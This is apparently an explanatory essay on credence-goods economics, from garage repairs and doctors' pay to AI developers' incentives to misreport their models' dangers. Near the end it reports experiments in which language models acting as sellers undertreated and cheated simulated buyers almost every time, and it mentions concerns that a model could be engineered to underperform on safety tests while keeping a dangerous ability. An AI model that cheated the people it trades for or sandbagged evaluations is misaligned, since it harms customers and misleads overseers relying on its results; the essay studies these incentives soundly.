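| Full fraud | 100% | 0% | 9.0 |

In the full-fraud equilibrium, every garage calls every fault major. Nobody pays for a second opinion because it would only repeat the first, so garages can lie without losing customers.

In the other two equilibria, garages sometimes lie and drivers sometimes check, at rates that leave garages indifferent about lying and drivers indifferent about checking. A garage that calls a minor fault major earns 7 instead of 3 if the driver accepts, but only three in seven of these drivers do. Some drivers accept a major diagnosis in the low-fraud equilibrium because it is probably true, and in the high-fraud equilibrium because the next garage would probably lie as well.

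Complete honesty is not an equilibrium here, because checking can restrain fraud only while enough fraud remains to make checking worthwhile. If every garage told the truth, no driver would spend 0.6 to confirm a diagnosis, and any garage could then call a minor fault major and earn the extra 4 without risk.

Public suspicion of experts helps buyers only up to a point. *Beliefs, credence goods and information campaigns* (Colombo and Ursino, 2020) models a market with second opinions in which only some experts are honest and buyers may be wrong about how many. The belief that is best for buyers generally differs from the truth, and it is more trusting than the belief that would make experts behave most honestly.

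Making second opinions cheaper can reduce or increase fraud, depending on the equilibrium. If the cost of a second visit falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the share of minor faults that garages call major falls from 25% to 18% in the low-fraud equilibrium but rises from 60% to about 70% in the high-fraud one. Sülzle and Wambach found that making insured customers pay a larger share of the bill, which also gives them more reason to check, likewise lowers fraud in one equilibrium and raises it in the other. It had no effect on the equilibrium in which garages call every minor fault major.

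Second opinions also use up resources. They are the only waste in this example, because every car gets the right part. Of the three equilibria, the full-fraud one is the worst for drivers but involves the least waste.

### Garages that specialise in minor repairs

The three equilibria depend on fixed prices. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that when garages are completely free to set prices, this overcharging cannot last, because a rival can specialise in gaskets by posting a low price for a gasket and a price for a cooler that is too high for anyone to pay. The specialist has no reason to call a minor fault major, since it would lose the customer, and liability prevents it from fitting a gasket to a car that needs a cooler.

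Wolinsky showed that customers' search for other opinions can lead experts to specialise in this way. Drivers go to the cheap garage first and move on to an expensive one only if the fault is major. Wolinsky's real-world example is the backyard garage that does small repairs and the certified dealer that does everything. This resembles separation, because the garage that discovers a major fault earns nothing from repairing it.

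This honesty requires some drivers to pay for two diagnoses. If each garage charges 1 for a diagnosis and specialists sell parts at cost, a driver spends 5.5 on average. A single garage that charged everybody 4 for the repair would bring the total to 5, including the diagnosis. But it would lose its cheap repairs to a specialist, which could charge almost 3 for a gasket and still have every driver come to it first.

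None of this happens if drivers can see which part they get, because competition then keeps prices close to cost and a second opinion would save them nothing.

### When two diagnoses match

A second opinion can also reveal whether the first garage made any effort to diagnose the problem. *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) studies experts who must make a costly, unobservable effort to find out what the customer needs. As Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain, all repairs in this model have the same cost and price, so an expert who knows the right one has no reason to conceal it. Experts are instead tempted to skip the diagnosis and guess which repair is needed.

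The model assumes infinitely many possible repairs, so a guess is never right and two guesses never match. If two garages independently recommend the same repair, both must have inspected the car. Customers therefore collect opinions until two agree, and a garage that guesses never makes a sale.

Here too, there is no equilibrium in which garages always inspect properly. If they did, the first diagnosis would be right and nobody would pay for another, so garages could stop inspecting without being caught. With fixed prices, and provided that search and effort are not too burdensome, there are again three equilibria. In one, garages never inspect and customers give up at once. In the other two, garages inspect some of the time.

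Price competition makes this worse. A garage recovers the cost of an inspection through its profit on the repair, so lower prices leave less to pay for the inspection. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky find that limiting price competition would increase welfare. In the basic model, where diagnosis takes no effort, price competition does not cause this harm.

Agreement is much weaker evidence when there are few possible answers. If a car needs either a gasket or a cooler, two garages that each toss a coin will agree half the time, and two that always recommend a cooler will agree every time.

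A second diagnosis is also less useful when experts make the same mistakes. Suppose two inspectors each miss one major fault in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same fault only one time in a hundred. If their errors all come from the same faulty instrument, both will miss it one time in ten, and the second inspection adds nothing.

Showing the second expert what the first one said can create this problem even when their instruments differ. Vaidya (2019), in *Second Opinions and Disclosure*, models a decision maker who consults several experts in turn. Disclosure sometimes reveals how strong an expert's evidence is, which makes the advice more useful. But it also leads experts to follow one another, which makes their recommendations less informative on average. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the experts are to be informed.

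Even honest mistakes can interfere with second opinions. Baumann and Rasch (2023), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, find that when the uncertainty is about recognising minor problems, the way experts and customers respond to better diagnosis may offset its benefits.

### Bad advice that keeps customers from leaving

The possibility of a second opinion can also give experts a new reason to lie. *A Theory of Fraud and Overtreatment in Experts Markets* (Alger and Salanié, 2006) considers customers who can check only part of the work. Garages then have to charge similar prices for a minor repair, such as a gasket, and a major one, such as a cooler, to avoid the temptation to cheat. Drivers with minor faults therefore subsidise the rest. If these drivers learn that their fault is minor, a rival can win them over with a cheaper gasket, so the garage has a reason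 to tell them the fault is serious.

In the equilibrium that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, garages prevent this by telling every driver that the fault is major. Drivers learn nothing from a diagnosis that everybody receives, so they have no reason to shop around. If drivers could see none of the work, the lie would not lead to any wasted work, because the garage could still fit a gasket. But drivers can see some of the work, so the garage has to do unnecessary work to make the lie believable.

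In *Experts vs. Discounters*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2009) reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Their experts must pay for a diagnosis that customers cannot observe, and they compete with discounters who sell the same treatments at cost but give no advice. If an inspection costs the garage 1, the garage will prefer inspecting to fitting coolers blindly only if it earns at least 2 more on a gasket than on a cooler. Competition then leads to prices of 4 for a gasket and 6 for a cooler. A large enough warranty payment on failed gaskets stops the garage from fitting gaskets blindly.

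But a driver who learns that the car needs a gasket can buy one from a discounter for 2. If the extra trip costs less than the 2 it saves, the driver will take the free advice and leave, and the garage cannot recover the cost of inspecting. A separate fee for the diagnosis would not solve this, because the garage could collect the fee without looking at the car. For some values of the costs and probabilities, drivers buy from discounters without getting a diagnosis, even though one would have been worth paying for.

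In another equilibrium, the experts make their own advice less reliable to protect the income that pays for inspections. They sometimes recommend a gasket for a car that needs a cooler, so a driver who takes the recommendation to a discounter risks buying the wrong part. As a result, some drivers get a smaller repair than they need.

In some models drivers seek second opinions only if these are cheap, while in others garages pay for diagnosis out of their profit on repairs and so need shopping around to be expensive. Bester and Dahm avoid this conflict by assuming that a driver who has signed the contract cannot leave without paying after hearing the diagnosis.

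## What the models predict for AI developers

An AI developer that tests its own model is in much the same position as the mechanic, except that it has to pay for safeguards on its own model if it reports a severe danger. The same report may also help it sell protection to others. Published work on AI as a credence good has mostly studied other problems, so the prediction here has to come from the models of mechanics and doctors.

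### AI as a credence good

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two companies selling AI whose reliability users cannot fully judge, even after using it. A more reliable system costs more to build and run, and it responds more slowly. Its maker can buy truthful certification, but only some users understand what the certificate means.

For example, suppose a more reliable system is worth 2 more to each user, but its slower responses reduce that benefit by 0.2, and it costs 0.2 more per user to run. If only one user in five can interpret the evidence of reliability, users will value the improvement at 0.4 on average, and will pay only 0.2 extra after allowing for the slowness. That covers the extra running cost but leaves nothing for development. If certification is too expensive to change this, neither company builds the more reliable system, even though it would create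 a net gain of 1.6 for every user it served. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap, and find that liability for errors makes it less likely. They do not model fraud or overtreatment, so nobody in their market gives a false diagnosis.

Companies often bill for language models by the token, a short piece of text, and customers have trouble checking the count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) finds that companies have a significant incentive to inflate the count and recommends pricing schemes that would remove that incentive.

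In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran market experiments with the same numbers as the leaking-car example. When language models played both the experts and the customers, and experts were free to leave a problem unsolved, no sales took place. The AI experts set aggressive prices and consistently intended to cheat, and the AI customers didn't trust them. Instructing the experts to care about others' payoffs reduced the cheating.

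Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goals. Markets worked very well if customers could see which goals the expert had chosen, but the improvement disappeared if they couldn't. These experiments concern the advice an AI gives rather than a developer's report on the AI's own dangers, but they suggest that customers respond when they can see an expert's motives.

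### Two opposite temptations

Consider a developer that has tested a new model and must report its danger as either mild or severe. Four amounts determine which report is more profitable:

- K is the cost of the safeguards and delay that follow a "severe" report.
- M is the extra profit from selling protection that a "severe" report brings in.
- qL is the expected penalty for understating a severe danger, where q is the chance that the developer gets caught and L is what it then loses.
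- r is the cost to the developer of a false alarm.

If the danger is severe, admitting it costs the developer K − M and hiding it costs qL, so the developer understates the danger when K − M exceeds qL. If the danger is mild, an honest report costs nothing, while an exaggerated one earns M and costs K + r, so the developer overstates the danger when M exceeds K + r. The table shows three cases with K = 100, qL = 20 and r = 10.

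| M | Cost of admitting a severe danger | Cost of hiding it | Gain from exaggerating a mild danger | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | −110 | Understates severe dangers |
| 90 | 10 | 20 | −20 | Reports honestly |
| 130 | −30 | 20 | 20 | Overstates mild dangers |

With these illustrative numbers, the developer is honest whenever M is between 80 and 110. This calculation is an inference from the credence-goods models, not a published result.

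Equal mark-ups correspond to the case where M equals K, because the developer then does equally well from either report. Without penalties, the developer would report honestly only in that case. With penalties, it reports honestly when M is anywhere from K − qL to K + r.

A garage can choose equal mark-ups because it sets both prices, but an AI developer has no comparable way to make K and M equal. K depends on engineering work and the sales the developer loses by waiting, while M depends on how many banks and hospitals buy security software, so the two would be close mostly by luck.

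M can also be positive for a developer that sells no protection. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening test results can be good publicity, because a model that could help a hacker is evidently capable. Leicht also complains that developers have published worrying results and released their models anyway. If a developer could announce a severe danger without adding safeguards, K would be close to zero, and exaggeration would be profitable once M exceeded 10.

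### What a ban on selling safeguards would do

If a ban on selling protection reduces M from 130 to zero, the developer stops exaggerating mild dangers but starts understating severe ones. Admitting a severe danger now costs it the full 100, while the expected penalty for hiding one is still only 20.

The same ban would make the honest developer with M = 90 dishonest. A developer with M = 50 understates severe dangers with or without the ban.

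The ban fails because it takes away the developer's profit from safeguards but still makes the developer pay for them. For the ban to produce honest reports, the expected penalty for understatement would have to rise from 20 to 100, or safeguards would have to become much cheaper. Alternatively, someone who neither pays K nor earns M could make the diagnosis, or the sales could continue with a higher penalty for false alarms. Raising r from 10 to 30 would be enough to stop the exaggeration at M = 130, and the income from sales would still reduce what the developer loses by admitting severe dangers.

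Which mistake remains under the ban also matters. Exaggerating a risk wastes the cost of unneeded safeguards and whatever customers overspend, but understating a severe danger can leave it without adequate protection, which could cause far greater losses.

### Victims who are not customers

In the basic model, a driver will pay less to a garage that wastes the driver's money, so the garage has a reason not to do it. That incentive is much weaker when the people harmed are not customers.

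*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer whose product may harm everyone, including people who don't use it. The developer collects the product's full value through its price but suffers only its own share of the harm. Suppose there are 99 households and the product is worth 10 to each user. The developer will release it as long as each user causes no more than 10 of harm per person. But if we count the harm to all 100 parties, the developer and the 99 households, release is worthwhile only if each user causes less than 0.1 of harm per person.

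Between those limits, the developer goes straight to a full release when society would prefer a small trial first, and keeps selling products that society would withdraw. Guerreiro and colleagues add that a society that tested properly might want more ambitious AI than the developer would build, because it could withdraw the failures.

In their model, developers also have a reason to exaggerate risk. A tax could correct a developer's incentives, but it has to be higher if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. A developer could then pay less by pretending to be pessimistic.

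In the earlier calculation, harm to outsiders affects the developer only through the expected penalty, qL. That penalty of 20 might be a one-in-ten chance of losing 200. If 200 is all the developer has, it will behave the same way whether the harm is 200 or 2,000. Shavell (1986) proved the general point in *The Judgment Proof Problem* and illustrated it with someone who has $30,000 and treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

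How far this applies to AI companies is debatable. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most commercial insurers will cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet or Microsoft could have paid it, while several start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, was surprised to conclude that limited assets were not the main problem. Trout guessed that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout put more weight on the race for market share. But this argument covers only disasters that somebody could pay for, and some of the dangers developers test for could cost far more.

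Catastrophes are also rare, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that if buyers wait until failures occur to learn about safety, the harm may be irreversible. Since a year without a catastrophe exposes neither an understated danger nor a false alarm, q and r are both low. If qL falls from 20 to 4 and r from 10 to 2, the range of M in which honesty holds shrinks from 80–110 to 96–102. Poor evidence therefore makes honesty depend on an even closer match between K and M, without favouring either kind of lie.

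### Finding less by testing less

So far we have assumed that the developer knows how severe the danger is, but it could choose not to find out. At M = 90, the developer loses 10 by admitting a severe danger and 20 by hiding it, so it is honest about whatever it knows. But if skipping the test lets it plead ignorance and face an expected penalty of only 8, it will avoid even a free test.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) analyses a similar problem for ordinary products. If companies must publish what they learn about a product's risks, buyers get more of the existing information, but companies have less reason to investigate. Under voluntary disclosure, companies investigate more but withhold bad news. Buyers are only somewhat suspicious of a silent company, because it may not have investigated. The paper shows that either rule can be better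 for society. Its model assumes that the harm falls on buyers. When AI harms other people instead, buyers have less reason to avoid a silent company, so an AI developer should lose even fewer sales by staying silent.

A government can order companies to run particular tests, but it has to know which ones to ask for. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

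AI offers more room for this than bicycles do. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research priorities in AI reliability and security, notes that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's abilities to meet regulatory standards. It describes the worry that someone might engineer a model to do badly on safety tests while keeping the dangerous ability. Outside testers may not correct such understatements if they depend on the developer's goodwill. One interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

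Larger penalties can make this worse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that unless the law requires documentation, developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence of this from cyber insurance, where companies suppress investigation findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. Raising L may therefore lower q, so the expected penalty may rise less than a legislator intended, or not at all.

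### Reputation, conscience and competition

A developer caught lying may lose customers, which increases both qL and r. This works best for faults that customers encounter themselves. Trout expects AI companies to work hard to reduce fabricated answers, because unreliable systems sell badly, but sees little commercial reward for preventing a rare catastrophe. Developers also partly share a reputation. After an AI accident comparable to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, customers might distrust every developer, so the careless company would bear only part of the loss.

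Independent audits could make reputation more useful. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to gain an advantage with business and government customers. That would offset some of K, at least for those that can pass. But large companies with valuable brands have deceived people before, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* cites the car industry's falsified emissions data as an example. It adds that the growing number of small AI providers have less reputation to lose.

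False alarms also damage credibility. Leicht fears that a series of dramatic test results without consequences will give people a reason to dismiss a later warning that is justified. Here too, the developer at fault bears only part of the harm, because the loss of credibility would affect everyone who needs the public to take a danger seriously. Developers therefore have too little reason to avoid false alarms.

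Slight guilt is enough to keep a garage honest when its mark-ups are equal. At M = 0, however, the AI developer saves 80 by understating a severe danger, so its staff would have to care enough to give up that saving.

AI developers may not even notice a conflict of interest. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a hypothetical profitable plan with a 10% chance of causing human extinction. People's estimates of the risk vary, so if the company hires only people whose estimates are low enough, its staff will sincerely believe the plan is acceptable. In Liu's model, conscientious mechanics can make selfish mechanics' claims more believable, and a few scrupulous AI developers could do the same for a careless rival's reassurances.

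Competition helps drivers who can see which part the mechanic fitted, but it probably encourages AI developers to understate danger, because delay costs more when a rival could take the market. If a race raises K from 100 to 140, the developer with M = 90 switches from reporting honestly to hiding severe dangers, while the developer with M = 130 stops exaggerating and reports honestly.

Trout adds that start-ups with heavy losses may worry more about falling behind than about an unlikely disaster. As evidence, Trout cites press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence suggests companies neglect the problem, but it doesn't show that they misreport what they find.

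Competition among sellers of protection reduces M, which has the same effect. M also falls when one developer's warning about AI-assisted hacking helps its rivals sell security products. Competition may also make it harder for regulators to get reliable information from companies. In a 2024 model by Callander and Li, as summarised by Guerreiro and colleagues, this happens because established companies share the regulator's interest in protecting what already works, while new entrants have nothing to lose and push for approval regardless.

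### Telling a false report from caution or error

A developer is often unsure how dangerous its model is. Let p be its honest estimate of the chance that the danger is severe. Reporting "severe" costs K − M + (1 − p)r on average, and reporting "mild" costs p × qL. When M = 90, reporting "severe" costs less only if p is at least two-thirds.

That may be much too relaxed. If an unprotected severe danger would cause harm of 2,000, and safeguards costing 100 would prevent it, the safeguards are worth having whenever p is above 5%. A developer that followed this rule could be justified in reporting a severe danger even if 19 in 20 such reports turned out to be wrong. A single mistake is therefore weak evidence, and an investigator would learn more from the following observations.

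| What to examine | Sign of a self-serving report | Sign of good faith |
|---|---|---|
| **Overtreatment or justified caution?** | | |
| Danger ratings before and after the developer starts selling protection | Ratings rise without new test results | Ratings follow the test results |
| The developer's treatment of its own model | It warns customers but adds few safeguards itself | It delays the release or restricts its own staff |
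| Response to evidence that the danger is smaller | It repeats the warning and keeps selling | It lowers the rating and relaxes the safeguards |
| **Undertreatment or honest error?** | | |
| Direction of errors across many models | Mostly too low, especially near a threshold or a launch date | In both directions, or mostly too high |
| Internal records | Staff knew of dangers that the published report omitted | Staff believed what the company published |
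| Choice of tests | The developer drops tests that begin to find problems | It runs the tests it planned, whatever they find |

None of these is conclusive alone. The developer with M = 130 pays 100 for safeguards on its own model and still profits from exaggerating, so a visible sacrifice proves good faith only if it costs more than the resulting sales are worth. A better test would compare how developers that sell protection and developers that don't rate the same model.

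Internal records can mislead in the other direction. They will look clean if the company discouraged staff from writing things down or hired only people who were already optimistic. In either case, investigators could detect a bias from the direction of the errors, but they would need many reports whose accuracy they could judge. They can't wait for enough catastrophes, so they would have to rely on earlier evidence, such as how often outside testers find a dangerous ability that the developer had said was absent.

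## Laboratory experiments on honest and dishonest experts

The models mostly assume that sellers care only about money and that buyers can work out from a seller's prices what the seller has an incentive to do. Laboratory experiments can test both assumptions. The experimenter decides what each buyer needs and can therefore detect every wrong treatment and false bill, which is rarely possible in a real garage.

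### Sixteen rounds with 936 students

The first large experiment of this kind was the 2011 study by Dulleck and colleagues. In it, 936 undergraduates traded an abstract good with the same numbers as in the leaking car example. Payoffs were in points, and anyone who didn't trade in a round received 1.6.

Four sellers and four buyers formed a group and kept their roles for 16 rounds. In each round, the sellers posted prices and the buyers decided whether to trade, knowing they would have to accept whatever treatment they got. The seller then learned the buyer's true problem and chose which treatment to provide and which price to charge. Afterwards, buyers saw the bill and whether the treatment had worked, but did not learn which treatment they had needed. Sessions lasted about an hour and a half, and participants earned 14 euros on average.

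The experiment varied four conditions in every combination: liability, verifiability, competition and reputation. The first two were as in the basic model. With competition, buyers chose among four price lists, while without it the computer paired each buyer with one seller at random. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds but never learned how those sellers had treated anyone else.

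The table shows the results for the conditions without reputation. It gives undertreatment as a share of the buyers with major problems who traded, and overtreatment and overcharging as shares of those with minor problems. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved. A dash marks an abuse that the rules made impossible.

| Protection | Trade | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
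|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No competition** | | | | | |
| None | 45% | 53% | 6% | 88% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 5% | – | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | – | 2% | 75% | 84% |
| Both | 82% | – | 3% | – | 81% |
| **Competition** | | | | | |
| None | 73% | 73% | 8% | 79% | 13% |
| Verifiability | 88% | 53% | 13% | – | 34% |
| Liability | 99% | – | 6% | 70% | 92% |
| Both | 98% | – | 12% | – | 88% |

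In theory, a market without competition should collapse if it has neither liability nor verifiability, and either one should make it fully efficient. In the experiment, liability came close to making this market fully efficient, but verifiability produced no measurable improvement.

The unprotected market also did better than predicted, because some sellers were honest. With neither competition nor buyer protection, 27% of sellers gave every buyer the right treatment in all 16 rounds. A similar share always supplied the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one.

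Buyers in that market earned an average of 1.0 points per round, less than the 1.6 they would have collected by staying out, but they learned this slowly. Without liability or competition, buyers traded again 57% of the time after a successful treatment and 32% of the time after an undertreatment. Half of the buyers had minor problems in any given round, so a dishonest seller's cheap treatment worked for them and didn't reveal the dishonesty.

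Competition reduced the average price paid in the unprotected market from 7.1 to 5.4 and brought in many more buyers. Undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that competition makes sellers less honest. The evidence that competition failed to help is firmer, because trade rose by more than half and efficiency did not improve. Competition raised efficiency significantly only when buyers could see the treatment, and even then about two-thirds of the possible gains were not realized.

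Reputation had a small effect. In the unprotected market without competition, it raised trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56%. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that recognising a seller may have made buyers too trusting. Sellers behaved better when buyers had competition, reputation and verifiability together, and undertreatment fell to 36%.

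Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, used the same numbers to find out why reputation has so little effect. They compared sellers who set their own prices with sellers whose prices the experimenters had fixed. Sellers undertreated and overcharged significantly more when they competed on price. Buyers in the early rounds were less likely to return to a seller who had undertreated them if prices were fixed. When sellers set their own prices, those who had cheated offered lower prices in later rounds, which reduced the value of a good reputation.

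Mimra and colleagues also let some buyers see how every seller had treated every customer. When buyers had this information, undertreatment was lower with fixed prices and higher with price competition, but neither difference was significant. Overcharging under price competition was significantly higher when buyers had the information. More information about past conduct therefore doesn't necessarily help buyers who mainly look for a low price.

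### Why liability worked and verifiability did not

In the 2011 experiment, when verifiability was the only protection and buyers could not choose among sellers, only about 4% of price lists had the equal mark-ups through which verifiability was supposed to work. About 95% made the cheap treatment more profitable.

The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. At these prices, the mechanic fitted a gasket to every leaking car. They look fair because an honest seller and the buyer would each earn 4 on a minor problem and 2 on a major one.

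Sellers who chose equal mark-ups still overtreated 40% of the buyers who had minor problems, although they gained nothing by it. A 2017 paper by Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, summarised in Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review, attributes this to differences in how sellers feel about the buyer's earnings. Some want to help, some dislike earning less than the buyer, and some are spiteful.

Suppose a seller charges 4 for a cheap treatment and 8 for an expensive one, and the buyer has a minor problem. The seller earns 2 from either treatment, while the buyer earns 6 from the cheap one and 2 from the expensive one. A seller who resents the buyer's larger share can make their earnings equal, at no personal cost, by supplying the expensive treatment, which the buyer doesn't need.

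When mark-ups are equal, sellers earn the same profit whether they treat customers honestly or mistreat them out of spite. The theory predicts perfect treatment at these prices, so kind sellers cannot improve the outcome, but resentful ones can worsen it. In a market with no protection, the theory predicts that every seller cheats, so kind sellers can only improve the outcome. This could explain why markets with verifiability did worse than predicted and unprotected markets did better, leaving the two at about the same level.

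Outcomes under liability depend much less on sellers' motives. Sellers cannot undertreat, and neither a kind seller nor a spiteful one has any reason to provide an unnecessary expensive treatment, because it would cost the seller money without hurting the buyer. Overcharging remained common, but the gap between the two prices was usually small, so buyers lost little.

Kerschbamer and colleagues tested the explanation by fixing the prices themselves and classifying sellers by the treatments they chose. Only a minority behaved as if they cared only about their own earnings. Buyers may also have contributed to the difference between the two protections, because undertreatment causes a loss they can see, while overcharging only reduces their gains by an amount they cannot see.

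Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a 2013 experiment by Beck and colleagues in which sellers who had made a promise to the buyer cheated less, even though the promise was not binding. In a later experiment by Beck and colleagues, professional car mechanics were significantly more likely than other participants to supply unnecessary services. One possible reason is that the mechanics carried rules of thumb from their training into the laboratory.

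For AI, these results count against any plan that only makes a developer indifferent between reporting a mild danger and a severe one, because the report then depends on the attitudes of whoever writes it. The success of liability is harder to transfer to AI, because real laws can penalise undertreatment but not rule it out.

### A doctor who diagnoses for free

*Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets* (Greiner, Zhang and Tang, 2017) reports the most direct test of separation. In the baseline version of the experiment, one participant played a doctor who both recommended and supplied the treatment. Overtreatment was common, and there was also a smaller amount of undertreatment that theory had not predicted. In another version, a different doctor had to diagnose and prescribe for free.

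Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that separation reduced overtreatment by 26% and increased undertreatment by 19%, with a statistically insignificant efficiency gain of 5%. They don't specify whether these are percentages of the original rates or percentage points. A 26% reduction would take a rate of 50% to 37% on the first reading and 24% on the second. Percentage points seem more likely because undertreatment started from a low level. A 19% increase in a rate of, say, 10% would be less than 2 percentage points, which is too little to cancel much of the benefit of less overtreatment.

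The rise in undertreatment probably has the same cause as the failure of equal mark-ups, though this is an inference, not a finding of the experiment. A doctor who earns more from the expensive treatment will rarely prescribe too little. If a different doctor makes the diagnosis without pay, that incentive disappears, and no payment for accuracy replaces it. The diagnosing doctor can then be careless, try to save the patient money, or deny a colleague a profitable sale without losing anything personally.

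Greiner and colleagues also let the two doctors set their own prices, and efficiency fell. Neither doctor took enough account of the other's price, so the combined price often exceeded the treatment's value to the patient, who stayed away. In the leaking-car example, this would happen if an inspector charged 4 and a garage charged 7 for a repair worth 10. An outside evaluator of AI systems also needs an income, and these results suggest that the size of the fee and what it rewards matter as much as the separation.

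Separation is also incomplete if the treating expert can pay the diagnosing one. *Referrals in Healthcare Markets* describes an experiment on such payments. It notes that all the major Western healthcare markets prohibit them as unethical, although they increase efficiency in some economic models. A large enough fee could lead a general practitioner to send every patient to a specialist, including those who don't need one.

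### What a second look is worth

Buyers who distrust a diagnosis can also pay for a check. Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and Waibel tested two kinds of costly monitoring in an experimental healthcare market, with fines for doctors caught misbehaving. In one version, a third party inspected at random, and in the other, patients could request an inspection. Monitoring at the patient's request reduced undertreatment.

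Second opinions usually don't involve fines, so they work only if enough buyers find them worth the cost. Economists have studied this in experiments such as *Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services*, by Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, and a 2019 study by Agarwal, Liu and Prasad on buyers' own research and experts' diagnostic effort.

The 2011 results show that a second opinion would have to cost very little to be worthwhile. When sellers were liable but buyers couldn't see the treatment, sellers called 75% of minor problems major and billed for them as major. A buyer who was told a problem was major therefore had a 43% chance that it was minor. If another seller would tell the truth one time in four, and the two prices were 6 and 8, a second opinion would save the buyer 0.21 points on average, or about five cents. A buyer who had to pay more than that for a second visit would do better to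 accept the first diagnosis.

This calculation holds the sellers' behaviour constant, but the threat of losing customers might make them more honest. It also covers only overcharging. A second opinion is worth much more if it can prevent undertreatment, because at those prices an undertreated buyer loses the whole value of the cure.

### Paying by the service or by the patient

Experiments on doctors' pay change only what the expert earns from treatment and leave out diagnosis. In *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011) asked medical students how many medical services, from 0 to 10, they would give each of 15 imaginary patients. The students could see how each choice would affect their own profit and the patient's health. One group earned a fee for each service, and the other received a fixed payment per patient and paid for services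 out of it.

The patients were imaginary, but the experimenters converted the patients' benefits into money and gave it to a charity that paid for cataract operations in Zimbabwe. A student who neglected a patient for profit therefore left less money for people who needed eye surgery.

Students on the fixed payment provided about 33% fewer services than students paid a fee per service. They gave patients too little on average, while the students paid per service gave too much. Patients who needed a lot of care did better under the fee per service, and those who needed little did better under the fixed payment. Both groups of students gave considerable weight to the patients' benefit as well as their own profit.

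The same person can behave in both ways, depending on how they are paid. In the experiment in *Custom-made healthcare* (Keser, Montmarquette and colleagues, 2014), each doctor treated patients under both a fee per service and a fixed payment. Patients with the same illness and the same preferences received considerably more care under the fee per service. The doctors provided too much care when paid per service and too little when paid a fixed amount.

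Balafoutas and Kerschbamer discuss two further experiments that narrow the possible remedies. Brosig-Koch and colleagues found that practising doctors, medical students and other students all provided significantly more services when paid a fee for each one, so the effect isn't confined to beginners. Green found that adding a bonus for good health outcomes did not stop the overtreatment. An unnecessary service usually leaves the patient just as healthy, so the doctor can collect both the fee and the bonus.

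A developer that pays for its own model's safeguards is like a doctor who receives a fixed payment, while one that sells protection is like a doctor who is paid for each service. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues studied patients who could not refuse treatment or go elsewhere, and most people whom an AI disaster would harm are in the same position. The results give some reason to hope that a developer's staff would care about these people, but not enough to make the financial incentives irrelevant.

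### Language models as buyers and sellers

Two recent studies put language models into the same market. In the 2025 study, Erlei used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the seller and also ran markets in which humans dealt with humans or with the model. Without liability, human buyers were less willing to approach an AI seller than a human one, except when buyers could see the treatment and the model had studied 300 decisions by earlier human buyers. In that case, the model set prices that attracted more customers, and it undertreated them on a large scale.

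In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both buyers and sellers. Without liability, most single-round markets failed because buyers stayed away. When markets ran for 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers took part. The table compares undertreatment in the 16-round markets with the 2011 results, all with competition and without reputation.

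| Sellers | Undertreatment with no protection | Undertreatment with verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Human students | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | Almost 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own earnings | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise joint earnings | 6% | 3% |

One sentence in the instructions reduced undertreatment from nearly every case to almost none. Sellers who cared about fairness often overtreated instead, as some human sellers did, because this brought the buyer's earnings closer to their own. Sellers who maximised joint earnings set prices so low that they lost money in the unprotected market, which a real business could not do for long.

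The AI buyers did little to discipline dishonest sellers. Erlei and Meub found that these buyers looked at how low the prices were but ignored which treatment those prices made more profitable. The buyers also concentrated on the cheapest seller. In the unprotected market, sellers who had any customers averaged about three when the model had no stated goal, compared with 1.5 among the students. Verifiability often made the AI markets less efficient, and the effect of reputation depended on the sellers' instructions.

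These studies are useful evidence about markets where AI agents trade on people's behalf. For example, a hospital that lets an agent choose its security software might end up with the cheapest vendor, whatever that vendor's incentives. The results do not measure how honestly Anthropic or OpenAI reports the dangers of its own models. The experimenters told the models to pretend to be participants in a game, and the models' conduct depended heavily on the goal they were given. GPT-5.1 undertreating an imaginary customer is no evidence of what the staff and managers behind a company's danger report would do, because they have to think about investors, rivals, regulators and their own consciences.

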